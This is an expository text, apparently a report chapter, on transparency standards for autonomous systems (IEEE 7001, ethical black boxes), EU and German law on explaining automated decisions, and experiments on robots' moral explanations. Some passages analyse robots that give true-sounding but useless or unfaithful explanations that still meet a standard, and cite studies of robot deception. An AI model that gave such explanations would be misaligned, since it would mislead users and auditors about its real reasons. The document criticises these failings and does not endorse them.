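One example of a level 4 question is "what would you do if I forget to take my medicine?" The 80-year-old woman's daughter could have asked the care robot this before the tablet was missed, then checked the answer by leaving a tablet on the table and watching. A "what if" answer can be tested this way because it predicts behaviour that anyone can observe, whereas a "why" answer describes past events inside the machine, which she has no independent way to see. But the robot earns level 4 by having the function, whether or not anyone checks its predictions.

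The levels are cumulative for investigators but not for users. A robot at level 4 for investigators has everything required at levels 1 to 3. For users, a designer may provide the simulation of level 2 without the manual of level 1, and a robot with the "why" function of level 3 may have neither. A user grade of 3 therefore doesn't guarantee more information than a grade of 2. Because user grades identify types of feature, it would make little sense to average them or to rank two robots by them.

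### A toy bear and a cleaning robot

Winfield and colleagues apply the standard to two fictional products. The first is RoboTED, an internet-connected robot teddy bear. It talks through a cloud-based chatbot, recognises faces using cameras behind its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl. An earlier assessment of its ethical risks found that people could trip over it, its batteries could overheat, and hackers could break into it. A child might also become addicted to it or come to believe that it cares for them, and both child and parents might trust it too much. The bear had no data log, which would have made an accident nearly impossible to investigate. The grades assume that the makers have since added one.

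The second product is a hospital cleaning robot planned by nextVac, a maker of household vacuum cleaners. The company uses the standard to write a specification. It visits hospitals and care homes, decides which level the robot should reach for each group, drafts a design, assesses the design's ethical risks and repeats the process until the design is acceptable.

| Group | RoboTED: grade and evidence | Cleaning robot: required level and reason |
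|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents that explains the risks, and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a manual and an interactive guide for operators and facilities managers |
| Public | 1: it announces that it is a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2: it looks like a machine, signals what it is doing, and shows where its sensors are |
| Certifiers | 2: a toy safety certificate and a description of how the makers validated it | 3: similar documents and a simulation of the robot |
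| Investigators | 2: a log of inputs and outputs | 3: a log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers | 2: the ethical risk assessment | 4: certified quality management, a risk assessment, ethical governance and audit trails |

This kind of specification forces a company to explain why it leaves out certain levels. nextVac decides against "why" and "what if" functions because its robot will have only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. It leaves out logged reasons on similar grounds, and also because the robot doesn't learn. Both decisions seem sensible, and a hospital that disagreed would know what to object to.

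The bear is a harder case because it has a grade above 0 for all five groups, but those grades cover little of what happens in its conversations, where the worst risks on its list arise. Suppose it tells a frightened child that it will always protect her. Her parents have a manual that warns of over-trust, but they have no way to find out why the bear said it. An investigator with a level 2 log might recover the child's words and the bear's movements, but level 2 doesn't require a record of what the chatbot decided or why.

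The cleaning robot equals or beats it in every row, although its behaviour is much easier to explain. Part of its lead comes from the certified quality management and ethical governance process that nextVac had in place before it began to design the robot. These help a lawyer judge the company, but they don't explain any particular decision the robot makes.

### How a useless "why" button can pass

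According to Winfield and colleagues, the test at every level is whether the required property is "demonstrably present". A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for at least one group, so a robot whose only transparency measure is a good manual would comply. They therefore call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want makers to publish all the grades.

Even with the full set, a robot can have a required feature that isn't useful. Suppose the care robot has a "why" button, and the daughter presses it on the evening of the missed tablet. The screen reads, "I did not alert the nurse because the conditions for an alert were not met." The sentence is true, in plain English and about the cause of the robot's silence, but she learns almost nothing from it. The definition requires an explanation to be meaningful to her, so an assessor could object, but the draft offers no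 measure of how meaningful it has to be. The robot still has a good claim to level 3, because the button exists and produces an explanation of the previous action.

A false answer should be easier to exclude, because the definition requires honesty. But an assessor who only presses the "why" button can't tell a false answer from a true one. The assessor could roughly test whether the answer is faithful by comparing it with a log of the robot's reasons, which is level 4 for investigators. The standard doesn't require this comparison, and it may not always be possible. The grades for different groups are independent, so a robot may have a "why" button for its users and no log at all.

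Schor and colleagues found a further problem when they interviewed 22 designers, developers and managers about the user levels in late 2021. A software engineer with 30 years' experience tried to decide whether he had provided accessible information, a question about level 1, the easiest level. He would have to know what users wanted to find out, whether they preferred text or video, and whether they had a disability. "Nope, can't answer that question", he said. If an experienced engineer can't decide this, assessors may agree less readily than the standard's promise of objective assessment suggests. Winfield and colleagues graded fictional products themselves, so their examples don't show whether different assessors would agree.

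The same engineer advised writing such a specification as if a malicious colleague would "implement it to the letter in the most unpleasant way". If there were four reasons for refusing someone a loan, the colleague could give the most offensive one. A milder version of this choice arose in MedEthEx when two of its clauses supported the same advice.

Each interviewee judged one level in one of two scenarios from the standard, either a video site that moderates content or a company that scores loan applicants. Only four of the 22 thought the level was appropriate, 11 thought so under certain conditions, and seven did not. Several doubted that information alone would help. One said that loan applicants need to know how to improve their score, and that without this an explanation only lets the company justify itself. Another thought that video makers would be frustrated to learn the reasons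 for a decision only after they had finished the work.

In the accompanying survey, designers also disagreed with the order of the levels. Half of the 32 who rated level 2 called it difficult to provide, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. Only levels 1 and 5 matched the drafters' order, at the easy and difficult ends. Schor and colleagues recruited a small, mostly European sample through their own and professional networks, and they did not set out to assess the standard itself. An assessor with the whole document would have more information than their interviewees had. Their results are better evidence that the short wording is open to interpretation than that the levels are wrong.

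### The drafters' own difficulties

Winfield and colleagues report that the field was so young that they found it hard to judge what was practical to require, especially of neural networks. They could not always foresee why a group would want transparency, and without knowing the purpose, they struggled to say what should count as compliance. They were unsure whether words, diagrams or alarms were the best medium, and they worried that explanations might make people overconfident. They also saw conflicts with security and privacy. For example, an explanation of something RoboTED did could reveal personal information about the child who owned it.

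The drafters had difficulty deciding whether a log is enough or whether people need an explanation that puts the information in context. They discussed whether such context was desirable, because the system would have to interpret events, which could add errors or bias. A raw log is likely to be more faithful and an explanation easier to follow, and the drafters had no general rule for trading one against the other. They decided to give investigators the log and users the explanation, which is reasonable as long as somebody compares the two.

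"IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency" argues that transparency can be measured even though it isn't a physical quantity like energy consumption. How well a user understands a system depends heavily on its documentation, and what an investigator can discover ranges from nothing to a detailed timeline. Thresholds can be set along such a range, and a system can be checked against them. Each threshold has to be general enough to apply to any autonomous system and precise enough to allow a yes-or-no answer.

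This works fairly well as a reply about compliance. A hospital can write "level 3 for investigators" into a contract and reject a robot whose log leaves out decisions. Winfield and colleagues also argue that a low grade is useful because it exposes gaps in systems that learn. But thresholds of this kind measure only the opportunity to understand. An auditor could easily confirm that investigators have access to a complete log without finding out whether they understand the robot's decisions.

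### The ethical black box

The investigators' levels developed from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's 2017 proposal that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Larger aircraft have had flight data recorders since 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 parameters. In *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the IEEE Standards Association criticizes the simple recorders in driverless cars for showing investigators what went wrong but not why.

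*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of a common record format for robots that interact with people. Each record has the date and time, and can include commanded and actual motor positions, readings from touch and other sensors, camera frames, sound clips, typed commands and replies, and WiFi status. One field holds a code for the robot's decision, followed by the reason for it. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes a framework for investigating accidents with social robots and notes that investigators can work out a robot's pose from the sampled positions of its joints.

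Suppose the woman in the running example refuses an insulin injection, the robot stays silent, and she is taken to hospital. An investigator opens a box in which every field is in use:

1. The sound clips and camera frames show that she refused and that the robot was in the room.
2. The WiFi field shows that the connection was down at the time. That could explain the silence, but only if the robot had tried to send an alert.
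3. The decision field settles this. If it says "alert nurse", the investigator should look into the connection and ask why the robot had no other way to call for help.
4. If it says "no alert", the dead connection was a coincidence, and the investigator turns to the reason. An entry such as "risk low, privacy strong" would lead her to the risk value for missed insulin.

With a level 2 log, she would have the clips and perhaps the WiFi reading, and she might blame the connection for a decision the ethics module made. Level 3 prevents this mistake, but she needs level 4 to find the faulty value.

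Reasons are the hardest part to record. Sensor readings and motor commands usually pass through interfaces that an outside engineer can tap. The reasons are inside the control system, and Winfield, Booth and colleagues note that a robot's programming interface would not normally give access to them. A hospital could have a recorder fitted to its robot but would probably have to rely on the manufacturer for the reasons. With a module like MedEthEx, the manufacturer could log the duty values and the clause that decided the choice. If a neural network made the choice, there would be no such clause, so software would have to produce a reason another way, and the investigator would have to ask whether it was the real one.

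The black-box draft has gaps much like those of the levels. Its table of robot data requires only times, a record size and a checksum that detects corrupted data. Every other field is optional, including the decision and the reason for it, so a box that recorded little more than the time would seem to comply. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest, and a family that complains after a few months may find that the evidence is gone. This is less of a problem in aviation because people notice a plane crash at once, while a bad moral decision may go unnoticed for some time.

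The box must also be passive. Data flow from the robot to the box and never back, so the box can't influence the robot's behaviour. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues hope the box will help robots answer "why" questions, but they admit in a footnote that a robot would then have to read its own box, which breaks the rule. A designer could avoid this by giving the "why" button a separate source, but the daughter and the investigator might then receive different accounts of the same decision.

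### Writing a requirement that someone can test

A customer who wants more than the presence of a feature has to write the requirement herself. She can fill in the blanks in the form that Köhl and colleagues proposed, and more recent research covers the wording. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) drew 24 candidate properties of a well-written explainability requirement from the literature and interviews, and 20 practitioners ranked a shortened list. The resulting guideline has ten properties. To be verifiable, a requirement should give measurable criteria such as times, counts or percentages and avoid words like "user-friendly". To be complete, it should name the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome. It should also cover only one thing.

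Consider a demand that a care home might make: "The ethics module must explain its decisions clearly to the family." It fails on almost every count. Following the guideline, one could replace it with four requirements, with numbers chosen here only for illustration:

1. When a relative presses "why" after the robot has withheld an alert, the robot displays a text within five seconds.
2. The text names the duty that decided the choice and the risk value that the module used.
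3. The duty and the value in the text match the entry in the decision log.
4. After reading the text, at least 16 of 20 adults without technical training correctly predict whether the robot would call the nurse about a missed insulin injection.

The first is roughly what IEEE 7001 requires at level 3. The second excludes the useless sentence about unmet conditions. The third tests faithfulness, as far as the log can be trusted, and the fourth tests comprehensibility. If everyone guessed by coin toss, at least 16 of 20 people would answer correctly less than 1% of the time.

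Even so, the fourth requirement is weaker than it looks, because most adults know that insulin matters and might predict the call without reading the text. A fair test would also put the question to a second group that hadn't seen the text, and count only how much better the readers did. Even a large difference would show only that readers could predict the robot's behavior in one kind of case, which is a small part of what the care home meant by "clearly".

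The four requirements also leave some things out entirely. The original demand was about the family, while the new one is about 20 strangers who don't know the mother and have no quarrel with her. The requirements don't cover whether the risk value was right or whether privacy should have come first, so a robot with badly chosen values could meet all four. The daughter may also want to argue, but she can't reply to a single displayed text. The care home could add requirements for some of this, but each would again replace a judgement with something countable.

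Obaidi and colleagues met the same limit. The practitioners often put correctness among their five most important properties, but the guideline leaves it out. A requirement is correct if it matches what the stakeholders need, and nobody can tell that from its text. Obaidi and colleagues also built a tool in which a language model drafts requirements and scores them out of 100 against the guideline. A well-worded requirement could presumably score very well even if it specifies the wrong explanation.

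Six practitioners wrote requirements about 24% faster with the tool, taking 1 minute 25 seconds on average instead of 1 minute 51. Eighteen developers compared the results with requirements written by hand and found no significant difference in quality. Some drafts were still vague, such as one that required explanations to make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand" but didn't specify which parts were confusing or how to check whether the explanations had worked. The study was small, and its requirements came from reviews of ordinary apps, so requirements for an ethics module may well be harder to write.

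*In Terms of Explainability* sets a much higher standard for explanations, requiring that a correct one be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its context. In the care home, this would mean proving that the robot's model of its own decision process was accurate, which goes well beyond matching a log. The paper considers this achievable for systems but concedes that models of the context involve idealisations, which makes complete correctness a problem. A robot's model of a home would have to simplify the residents, whom its moral decisions affect.

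### Use since publication

IEEE accepted the standard in December 2021, hence its full number, 7001-2021, and published it as a 52-page document in March 2022 (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*). IEEE lists the standard as active and provides it free. The IEEE Standards Association presents it as a complement to CertifAIEd, its certification programme for ethical AI, which has criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy.

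Winfield, Booth and colleagues proposed judging the standard's success by whether people apply it to real systems and whether others develop versions for particular fields, such as autonomous vehicles or healthcare. There is little public evidence of either, and it consists mostly of references to the standard. *In Terms of Explainability* cites it and the EU's AI Act as recognising the need for standards on explainability, then sets out to supply definitions for them. *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists it among the technical standards to consider under the UK's principles for AI. These references show that specialists know of the standard, but they contain no grades for any commercially available robot.

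The people who would have to use the standard may also have been hard to reach. Of the 22 people Schor and colleagues interviewed, 18 did not use standards to design the parts of a system that users see, and about ten did not seem to know what an official standard was. The interviews took place before the standard was published, so they can't show how designers responded to the final version.

A newer standard, *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025*, also addresses AI transparency in Europe. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry (2025), it applies to any organisation and any application that involves an AI system. Schor and colleagues, who wrote while it was still in preparation, describe it as a taxonomy of information that can help people identify what needs to be transparent. A taxonomy can help a care home decide what to ask a supplier for, but it doesn't provide grades from 0 to 5 to put in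 the contract, as IEEE 7001 does.

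## What European and German law require to be explained

A company has to meet a level of IEEE 7001 only if it signs a contract that requires it, for example with a care home. Several European laws, however, oblige companies to explain or disclose how their machines decide, with or without such a contract. These laws use requirements such as "intelligible" or "clear and meaningful" rather than graded levels, and authorities and courts decide whether a particular explanation is good enough.

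### A car that must choose between harms

German law on driverless vehicles comes closest to regulating an ethics module. Much of its moral content comes from 20 rules published in 2017 by an ethics commission that the federal transport minister had appointed. The commission wanted cars to accept damage to property or animals if that would prevent injury to people. It prohibited choosing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and offsetting one victim against another, though it thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. It considered true dilemmas, between one human life and another, too dependent on the situation for the decision to be standardised or programmed in a way that was ethically beyond question.

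The commission also held that the public was entitled to suitably nuanced information about the new technology. It said that guidance on programming the vehicles should be as transparent as possible and that an independent expert body should review it.

Germany wrote some of this into law in 2021. The bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, aimed to take driverless vehicles beyond trials and into regular operation. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires them to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

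1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider how important each is, and human life has the highest priority.
3. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

The details are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which regulates the approval and operation of autonomous vehicles. The vehicle must detect the people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to every interest affected, predict how everything will move, and manoeuvre accordingly. If it must endanger either its occupants or other people, it may not protect the other people less than its occupants.

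Suppose a driverless shuttle carrying one passenger comes round a bend and finds a cyclist lying in the road, too close for it to stop in time. If it can avoid him by steering into a parked car without endangering anyone, the law requires it to do so. The law gives much less guidance if the only way round him leads into the path of a lorry. The shuttle must not favour its passenger or consider either person's age, but these rules don't determine whom to endanger. The regulation requires a swerve only if it puts nobody at risk, so a cautious manufacturer would probably have the shuttle brake in its lane. The cyclist would still be in danger, and the manufacturer might then have to show that it hadn't given his safety less weight than the passenger's.

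Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, points out that companies have to program such decisions in advance. There is therefore something to explain before any accident happens.

### Who may look inside the car

Under these rules, the Federal Motor Transport Authority has a right to see how the shuttle chooses, but the family does not. According to the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, a manufacturer must give the authority a description of the vehicle's functions, a safety concept and a catalogue of test scenarios to get an operating permit. Later, the authority can demand further documents and access to the software and algorithms. A manufacturer that withholds documents commits an offence, and one that withholds data essential to the permit can lose that permit.

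The vehicle's keeper, the person or company that operates it, receives the safety concept and a manual on maintenance, faults and safe operation. The manual doesn't have to explain how the car ranks harms. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observe in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that a private person could hardly fulfil a keeper's duties under the new law, so most keepers will probably be businesses.

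The text of the reform sent to the Bundesrat (2021), Germany's upper house, requires the manufacturer to inform the keeper precisely, clearly and in plain language about privacy settings and data processing. It does not extend this duty to the choice between harms, although legislators could easily have done so.

An accident investigator would not find the reasons in the vehicle's data store either. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr lists 13 items that the store must record, including position, speed, acceleration, weather, software version, commands sent from outside, and which safety systems were active and what triggered them. The list doesn't include how the car classified the cyclist, the risks it assigned or the manoeuvres it rejected. Because the list is exhaustive, the store holds less about decisions than an ethical black box that uses all its fields. Someone injured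 in a crash may be able to obtain the data under section 1g of the Act for a damages claim, but would still have to infer the reasons from the car's movements.

The regulation is much more exact about physics. Suppose a car cuts in front of a driverless car that is approaching it at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) relative to its own speed. The regulation assumes that the driverless car needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to build up to a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. Half of the build-up time counts as lost, so the shortest time to impact at which the car must still avoid a collision is

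0.1 + 0.3/2 + 13.9/(2 × 6) = 1.41 seconds.

For a vehicle with standing passengers, which can't brake as hard, the threshold is 3.05 seconds. The duty applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it crossed into the lane. Two inspectors with the same measurements would agree on whether the vehicle had passed. Below the threshold, the car must brake and minimise the consequences while weighing the danger to its occupants, but the regulation gives no numerical criteria for this. The manufacturer must test every relevant requirement at least in simulation, but the regulation sets no pass mark for the rule against ranking other people below the occupants.

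German law thus publicly states the moral limits and lets one authority check the programming in private. This is a workable way to look for forbidden rankings if the authority has the skill to read the software. It only partly meets the commission's aim of informing the public, because a manufacturer can comply without telling passengers or pedestrians anything about how its cars choose within those limits.

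### A right to information about automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

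Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask what personal data an organisation holds on them. For certain automated decisions, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them. Under Article 12, the organisation must answer in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, in clear and plain language. Neither article defines "meaningful", and lawyers argued for years over whether the wording gave people a right to an explanation.

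The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that because of a trade secret it did not have to add anything to what it had already provided.

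In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had infringed Article 15. The agency had sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, which didn't let her understand how it had calculated the score. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused because it thought the agency had already provided enough information, although the agency had supplied nothing new since the ruling.

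CK challenged the refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. The expert listed the minimum the agency would have to disclose: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after her own score.

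The Vienna court had good reason to want the information checked. The information CK received, including her score, indicated very good credit, but the assessment actually used had led to her being refused over €10 a month. These were strong signs that the explanation was unfaithful, in the sense used for the care robot. CK could notice this only because the explanation contradicted the result. If the agency had sent her an equally false explanation with a bad score, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

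### Why handing over the formula is not enough

The Court of Justice of the European Union began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ in sense across the GDPR's equally binding language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise that the information is useful, the Romanian that it is relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it is important. The English and German words can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be both worth having and easy to understand.

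The court then asked what the information is for. CK has a right to contest the decision, and she can't use it properly if she doesn't understand the reasons. The court therefore concluded that Article 15 gives her a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The word "actually" makes faithfulness part of the legal standard. If the agency had used a different assessment from the one it described to CK, it would have to explain the difference.

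Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the agency's method doesn't excuse it from giving an explanation. CK must at least be able to understand which of her personal data the system used. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

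The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested that telling CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result might be a sufficient explanation, if the Vienna court found it transparent and intelligible enough. This kind of explanation is counterfactual, and someone with access to the system could check it with a counterfactual test.

Such an explanation can still mislead. For example, a simple score might give up to 10 points each for age, address and payment history, and require 18 points for a contract. An applicant who gets 4, 6 and 7 points has 17, so one more point from any factor would have been enough. The agency could truthfully tell her that a slightly better payment record would have got her the contract, and leave out that living in a different street would have done the same. She might accept the first explanation but want to challenge the second.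 She could probably object to this omission under the judgment, because she is entitled to know which of her data the system used, but she would first have to suspect that something had been left out.

### When the method is a trade secret

Austrian law excluded access to information, as a rule, if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see. The right to an explanation isn't absolute, but protecting other interests should not result in a refusal of all information.

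This separates access for checking a decision from access for understanding it. A judge may see the formula, while CK may get only a page in plain language. IEEE 7001 similarly distinguishes investigators from users. A judge with both documents is well placed to compare them, but she receives the formula so that she can weigh the competing interests, and the judgment includes no method for testing whether the explanation matches the formula.

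### From credit scores to ethics modules

Dun & Bradstreet's credit-scoring system estimated how likely CK was to pay. It did not assess what anyone ought to do, so the case provides no ruling on moral reasoning.

Some of the law would still apply to a machine that used personal data to make a moral decision with serious effects. The company responsible would have to explain the principles the machine had actually applied, in a form the affected person could follow. For a system like MedEthEx, a printout of all four clauses would probably not be enough, and the company might also explain how the advice would have changed if the nurse had rated the harm differently.

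It might not matter that MedEthEx only advises. In 2023 the same court ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which supplied scores to other companies. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a contract. By analogy, a court could treat a module's advice as a decision if nurses almost always followed it. A court could also reject the analogy, which would be considerably weaker if nurses really examined the advice.

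The daughter in the missed-dose example would have more trouble getting an explanation, because the data are her mother's and so is the right of access. The robot's decision not to report one missed blood-pressure tablet is probably not significant enough for Article 22, though a decision not to report missed insulin might be. Even if the right applied, it would only secure an explanation. The mother could learn that privacy had outweighed risk, but nobody would have to justify that judgment. Similarly, the agency would have to tell CK which principles it had used without having to show that they were fair.

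### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that depend on how risky a system is. It distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that include the system's limits and known risks.

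Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about her on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit scoring, access to public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

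| Provision | Who owes it | To whom | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| German regulation, section 5 | Manufacturer of a driverless vehicle | Federal Motor Transport Authority | Documents and, on request, access to software and algorithms |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation responsible for the data processing | Person whose data it processes | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |
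| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by the decision | Clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Suppose a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients, and a man with chest pain has to wait behind two others. The software company must give the hospital the information it needs to interpret the ranking. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the hospital must explain to him the ranking's "role" in the decision and the decision's "main elements". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies if a doctor made the final decision. But its requirements are modest. The hospital could perhaps meet them by telling him that the software rated his condition as less urgent and that the doctor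 agreed, without explaining how the software weighs one patient's need against another's.

Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act do not apply directly to the driverless shuttle, because the Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle legislation. A care robot might count as high-risk if it were a medical device. Article 13 would then apply, but not Article 86, which covers only the uses listed in Annex III.

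Under the original Act, the high-risk duties, including Article 13, would have applied from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

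It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the proposal left its date at 2 August 2026. If the final law kept that date, the right to an explanation already formally applies. However, it depends on the high-risk category, and Article 6, which defines that category, is in one of the postponed sections. A hospital could therefore argue that it owed a patient no explanation under Article 86 until the category took effect in December 2027.

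### Standards instead of scores

A company can reasonably object that it doesn't know how to comply with words like these. CK's case supports the objection, because competent people applied the same phrase to the same customer and reached different conclusions. The City of Vienna thought the agency's information was sufficient, although the Federal Administrative Court had already found that it wasn't. The expert wanted a formula that the EU court later held to be inadequate by itself. Engineers have an even harder task because they have to settle the design before any court sees it. Poszler's dissertation lists value-laden terms in the ethics of self-driving cars that still need technical specification.

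The usual objection to a fixed score is that a company could meet it without giving a useful explanation. If the law had required companies only to state the weight of each factor, the sentence about equal weighting might have passed. If it had adopted the expert's list, the agency could have sent CK a formula and a table of intervals that she could not follow. A court can reject both because it asks whether the explanation served its purpose of letting CK contest the decision. It can also respond to evasions nobody foresaw when the law was written, such as the useless "why" button.

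This reply seems right about individual cases, but it assumes that cases get to court. CK pursued hers over €10 a month, and the EU court ruled more than five years after an Austrian court had first found in her favour. Most people would give up, so most explanations are never tested in court. A verdict can also establish that one explanation failed one person, but a regulator would still need something to count to know whether explanations in general were improving.

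The German regulation offers one way to combine the two approaches. In several places, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr sets the flexible standard that methods must reflect the state of the art, then treats a manufacturer as compliant if it follows a named technical norm such as ISO 26262 on functional safety. When another vehicle has right of way, the car must stay more than three seconds from a possible collision with it, but the manufacturer may depart from that value if it gives and documents sufficient reasons. Legislators could treat explanations similarly, by accepting a test of whether readers can predict the system's decisions as one way to show that an explanation is intelligible. Courts would still have to be free to find that a particular person had received a useless explanation, or the test would become another score to meet as a formality.

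## Experiments on how people judge a machine's moral explanations

Experimenters give the same explanation to many people and record what they think or do next, whereas a court decides whether one explanation was good enough for one person. People's reactions can show whether an explanation is plausible and comprehensible, but not whether it is faithful, as with the care robot's false sentence about respect. The closest an experiment can come to testing faithfulness is to deliberately give people a false explanation and count how many notice.

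### Clarity, prediction and trust

The easiest measure to collect is self-reported clarity, where people rate how well they understood an explanation. A prediction task is more demanding because people must predict what the machine will do in a new case. Calibrated trust means relying on the machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. To test it, researchers need to know which of the machine's decisions were mistakes.

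An explanation can do well on clarity and badly on prediction. Suppose the care robot multiplies a risk value for each drug by the number of doses missed in a row, and calls the nurse if the result is 6 or more. The blood-pressure tablet has a risk value of 2, so the robot stays silent after the first refusal. Its screen reads, "Missing one tablet carries little risk, so I respected your mother's wish." Twenty relatives of care-home residents read this and give it an average of 6.4 out of 7 for clarity. They then predict what the robot will do about five other refusals, with these invented results:

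| Refusal | Risk value × doses missed | Does the robot call? | Correct predictions out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure tablet, second day running | 2 × 2 = 4 | No | 9 |
| Blood-pressure tablet, third day running | 2 × 3 = 6 | Yes | 8 |
| Insulin, first day | 9 × 1 = 9 | Yes | 19 |
| Vitamin pill, fifth day running | 1 × 5 = 5 | No | 11 |
| Antibiotic, second day running | 4 × 2 = 8 | Yes | 8 |

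The relatives get 55 out of 100 predictions right. Without the insulin question, which they could have answered from general knowledge, they get 36 out of 80, slightly worse than chance. The sentence on the screen is true and easy to read, but it leaves out that missed doses add up.

Suppose someone typed 1 instead of 4 as the antibiotic's risk value, so the robot wrongly stays silent on the second day. Relatives with calibrated trust would accept its silence about the vitamin pill and challenge its silence about the antibiotic. If 18 of the 20 relatives accepted both, a questionnaire would show high trust, even though the explanation had helped almost nobody catch the mistake.

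Making a model easier to predict may not make people trust it more. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, summarises an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that varied how many inputs a model used and whether people could see its workings. People found it easier to predict the output of a model with few inputs, but neither change affected how willing they were to follow its advice. Seeing too much of the workings could even lead them to follow the model when it was wrong, because the extra information overloaded them.

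### Robots that explain or justify a choice

In a 2023 paper, Bertram Malle and Elizabeth Phillips compared explanations with justifications from robots that have to break one norm to keep another. The main result is the paper's title, *A Robot's Justifications, but Not Explanations, Mitigate People's Moral Criticism and Preserve Their Trust*. If this holds for the missed dose, the daughter will blame the robot less when it tells her that a competent adult may refuse a tablet than when it says it rated the risk as low.

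Her reaction would be sensible, because a good justification is a reason to think that the robot acted rightly, and people should blame it less if it did. But this makes blame a poor proxy for transparency, because the robot with the dead wireless link could offer the same justification. A manufacturer that wanted fewer complaints would have a motive to display justifications and leave out the explanations.

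Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on what the robot did and on the reason it gives. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) cites research in which justifications repaired trust and reduced blame after robots violated social norms, then examines whether people can think of justifications for a robot that deceives. Participants offered the fewest justifications when the robot concealed something about itself, and were also most likely to implicate someone other than the robot in those cases. People apparently find it hard to excuse a machine for not being open about what it is doing.

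An earlier study, *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (2021), found that a robot's account of its behaviour had very little effect on how people judged it. The robot did something morally ambiguous and described it in one of five ways, for example as the good, the logical or the normal thing to do. People who watched on video judged the robot much the same whichever account it gave. People in the same room as the robot held it less responsible for one type of behaviour when it called that behaviour normal, but no account changed how much they trusted it. These results don't directly contradict Malle and Phillips, since claiming to have done the normal thing is a weak justification, but they suggest that not every respectable-sounding reason will calm people down.

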